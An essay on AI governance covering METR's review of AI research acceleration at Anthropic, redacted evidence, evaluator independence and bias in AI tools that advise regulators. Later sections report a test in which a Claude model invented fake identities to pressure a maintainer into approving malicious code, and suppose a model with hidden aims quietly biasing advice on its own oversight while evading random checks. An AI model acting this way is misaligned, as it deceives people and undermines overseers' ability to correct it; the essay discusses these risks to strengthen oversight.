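METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data. An index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from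 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a speed-up above 2 plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks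 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Redaction was a smaller problem earlier in the year, when METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Redaction may have been heavier for the November conclusions because evidence about how a company speeds up its research is also useful to its rivals.

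Anthropic gives this as its reason, which isn't only commercial, because publishing the details could speed up a race that governments may want to slow down. But this is a weaker argument against showing the details to an overseer in confidence. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

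METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. Midway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check could have given outsiders a rare measure of whether the safety loop was keeping up with the capabilities loop.

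Public bodies have similar conflicts. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), another committee chair questioned why Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while working for Anthropic. Such conflicts matter because people who can't see the evidence have to rely on the independence of those who can. They don't show that anyone softened a judgement, and METR published findings that embarrassed the company.

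Governments withhold evidence too. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models before their release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration wouldn't release information about the framework, so voters can't tell whether the tests are demanding or what happens when a model fails.

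### Can better reasoning replace missing facts?

Good reasoning can get more out of public facts. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, so she tried to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. If AI doubles overall progress while training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. These improvements depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying progress by 2.5 takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as much labour. She then raised her estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

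The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first figure becomes 2.5^(1/0.3), or about 21. If it is 0.7, the figure is 3.7. Evidence about what limits Anthropic's research would help choose between these figures, but Anthropic redacted much of it. An AI tool could repeat the calculation with many different weights, but that wouldn't show which weight is right.

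In a simplified example with invented numbers, a legislator who has studied all the public evidence thinks the true speed-up is equally likely to be above or below 2. The withheld evidence correctly indicates which it is 80 percent of the time.

| What the legislator receives | Chance of a speed-up above 2 after an alarming result | Chance after a reassuring result or silence |
|---|---|---|
| A better analysis of the same public evidence | 50% | 50% |
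| The withheld evidence | 80% | 20% |
| A summary from an evaluator who reports it correctly 90% of the time | 74% | 26% |
| A summary from an evaluator who keeps quiet about half of the alarming evidence | 80% | 40% |

An independent evaluator can tell a legislator most of what they would learn from the evidence itself. An evaluator who fears losing access does the most damage by staying silent, because the legislator can then take little reassurance from silence.

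Better tools are more useful to an overseer who already has the data. METR used Anthropic's AI for free during the project, mostly for data analysis. A company is unlikely to let an evaluator send its secrets to a rival's model, so the evaluator may have to analyse the company's data with the company's own AI.

AI also seems less helpful in deciding what to look for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

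### How a supplier's model can tilt advice

A model's advice can suit the company that trained it even if the company never gave it secret orders. During training, the model learns to give answers that its graders, whether people or other AI models, rate highly. If they give higher ratings to summaries that sound balanced, the model might describe comments that run nine to one in favour of outside audits as "divided", even though every sentence in the summary is true. The company chooses the graders and their instructions, and it can add further instructions whenever the model runs.

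The experiments with warm-sounding models and the openly persuasive chatbot showed that such choices can strongly affect how accurate or persuasive a model is. Neither experiment tested whether a model favours its own maker when advising on regulation.

An office could test this itself by writing 200 pairs of cases that are identical except that one concerns the supplier and the other a rival, then asking the model what penalty it recommends in each case. Suppose the model treats the two companies alike in 160 pairs, is harsher on the rival in 30 and is harsher on the supplier in 10. If it had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about twice in a thousand tests. But the test wouldn't detect a model that was too lenient with every AI company.

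Models can also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If an office asks a model to choose between the model's draft and an official's, the office could end up with the worse one. Officials could avoid this by choosing between the drafts themselves, without knowing who wrote them.

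It would be worth testing whether the same preference affects how models summarise public comments. If models favour text that resembles their own, they might give more weight to a polished AI-written submission than to an interpreter's plainly worded complaint.

### Who controls the models

A company that runs both a public forum and the AI used in it can influence debate without writing anything false. SpaceXAI, for example, runs both Community Notes and its largest AI writer. If the AI writer started skipping misleading posts about AI companies, human raters might not notice, because they can judge only the notes they see. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the topics of AI-written and human-written notes. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI has done this.

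A supplier can also change a model while an institution is using it. If a ministry sorts half its public comments before an update and half after, an apparent change in public opinion may be due only to the update. The ministry should therefore insist on keeping one version until it has sorted them all.

Public bodies may not get the best models at all. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before a regulator can. With g = 1 in the earlier model of the race, the company's AI is about 1.6 times as capable as the regulator's. At the growth rate METR has measured since 2023, it is about 2.6 times as capable. The company can use this advantage to develop AI and to argue about the rules.

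Unreleased models also make it harder for outsiders to judge progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that including the internal models makes the acceleration clear.

Government testing may also miss companies' internal use of models. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer to an MP's question about Anthropic's decision to pause a release, a British minister said that the country's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment. If "deployment" means public release, a company could use a model in its own research for months before such a test, or never submit the model if it doesn't release it.

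### Asking an AI about its own oversight

The conflict of interest described so far is the company's, but a model might also have aims that nobody chose, because training rewards what a model does and can't directly check why. During training, a model that shares its developers' goals may behave the same as one that has only learned to give approved answers.

If an AI model has aims that people don't know about, retraining it or switching it off would interfere with almost any of them, so the model would have a reason to favour weak oversight. That makes it a poor adviser on how to govern AI. A regulator can discount a company's advice because it knows roughly what the company wants, but it can't do this with a model whose aims are unknown.

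The model wouldn't have to mislead anyone often. If it makes 1,000 recommendations a year and biases only the ten that affect its own oversight, an official who checks 50 at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. It would be better to identify the recommendations that affect AI oversight and have people check every one.

The worry grows as models become more capable, because they can argue more convincingly for bad advice and are better at recognising tests. Officials will also tend to give them more important work once they have done well on easier tasks. The danger is therefore greatest within Carlsmith's useful range, where AI can contribute most to governance.

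There is some evidence that models will deceive people, though it isn't evidence that they have aims of their own. According to Bot Mutiny, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A model can do this just by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, but a regulator who received comments from such fake identities would be misled whatever the model's reason.

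Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in October, includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Claude's approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe, because a model with hidden aims would also have good reason to approve. Criticism from Claude is more informative. It could point out mistakes, and people can check it without trusting the model.

### Remedies for biased tools

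An office could ask models from several companies the same question and have a person look into every disagreement. This would expose a model that favours its own maker. It works less well when the models make similar errors. AI companies may also share an interest in light regulation, so agreement between their models is weakest as evidence about how strictly to regulate the companies, which is what the office is trying to decide.

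A public body could also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The supplier then can't change the model or see what officials ask it, and an evaluator could use it to analyse secret data without sending the data to another company. But the model keeps any bias from its training, and the parameters don't reveal how the developer trained it. Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, so the public body should test whether they are good enough for the job, though sorting comments may not need the best model. A government could also bias a model it runs itself, which is a reason to let the opposition and outside researchers run the same version.

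Publishing a model's instructions would show whether it had been told to argue for one side, and publishing its logs would let outsiders reproduce its summaries. Neither would reveal a bias from training, and public logs could expose what people wrote in confidence. There may also be too many logs for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person working full time would need about 85 years to read those at a minute each. It is more practical for people to read a random sample and compare their judgements with the model's.

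Human ratings leave the final judgement with people, as in Community Notes. Raters can notice that a summary is rude or one-sided, but not that it omits a fact they have never heard of. Their time is limited, so an office should spend it on the decisions where the supplier has the most at stake.

### Audits and legal rights to evidence

These remedies deal with biased tools but don't give an overseer new facts about a company. Getting those requires someone to have access inside the company. Even preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for break-ins, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company came across them while collecting material to share with METR.

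But an auditor who needs the company's permission can examine only what the company allows, as the cancelled check on computing power showed. Auditors also need a way to confirm that the company has fixed the problems they find. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Auditors would be more independent if they had longer contracts that the company couldn't cancel, were paid from a public fund, and were barred from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards.

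If overseers had a legal right to evidence, they would not need a company's permission to see it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. But a subpoena can only obtain existing records, and a company that expects one may stop writing down its estimates. Legislators could therefore require companies to record certain facts and report them in confidence, such as how they divide their computing power and when a new model becomes available to most employees. Brinsa identifies that availability date as one of the most useful dates in METR's study.

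Officials would still need the skill to interpret the evidence and the security to protect it, since a leak could help other developers catch up. They might also keep the evidence from the public, as the US administration has done with its testing framework. A law could require officials to publish their conclusions and how confident they are, and let a judge, not the company or the minister, settle disputes over redactions.

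A country would find such a law hardest to enforce if the developer could leave that country without losing much. A small country that asked for a developer's research records might have nothing to threaten the developer with, and would have to rely on the developer's home country to share what it learned.
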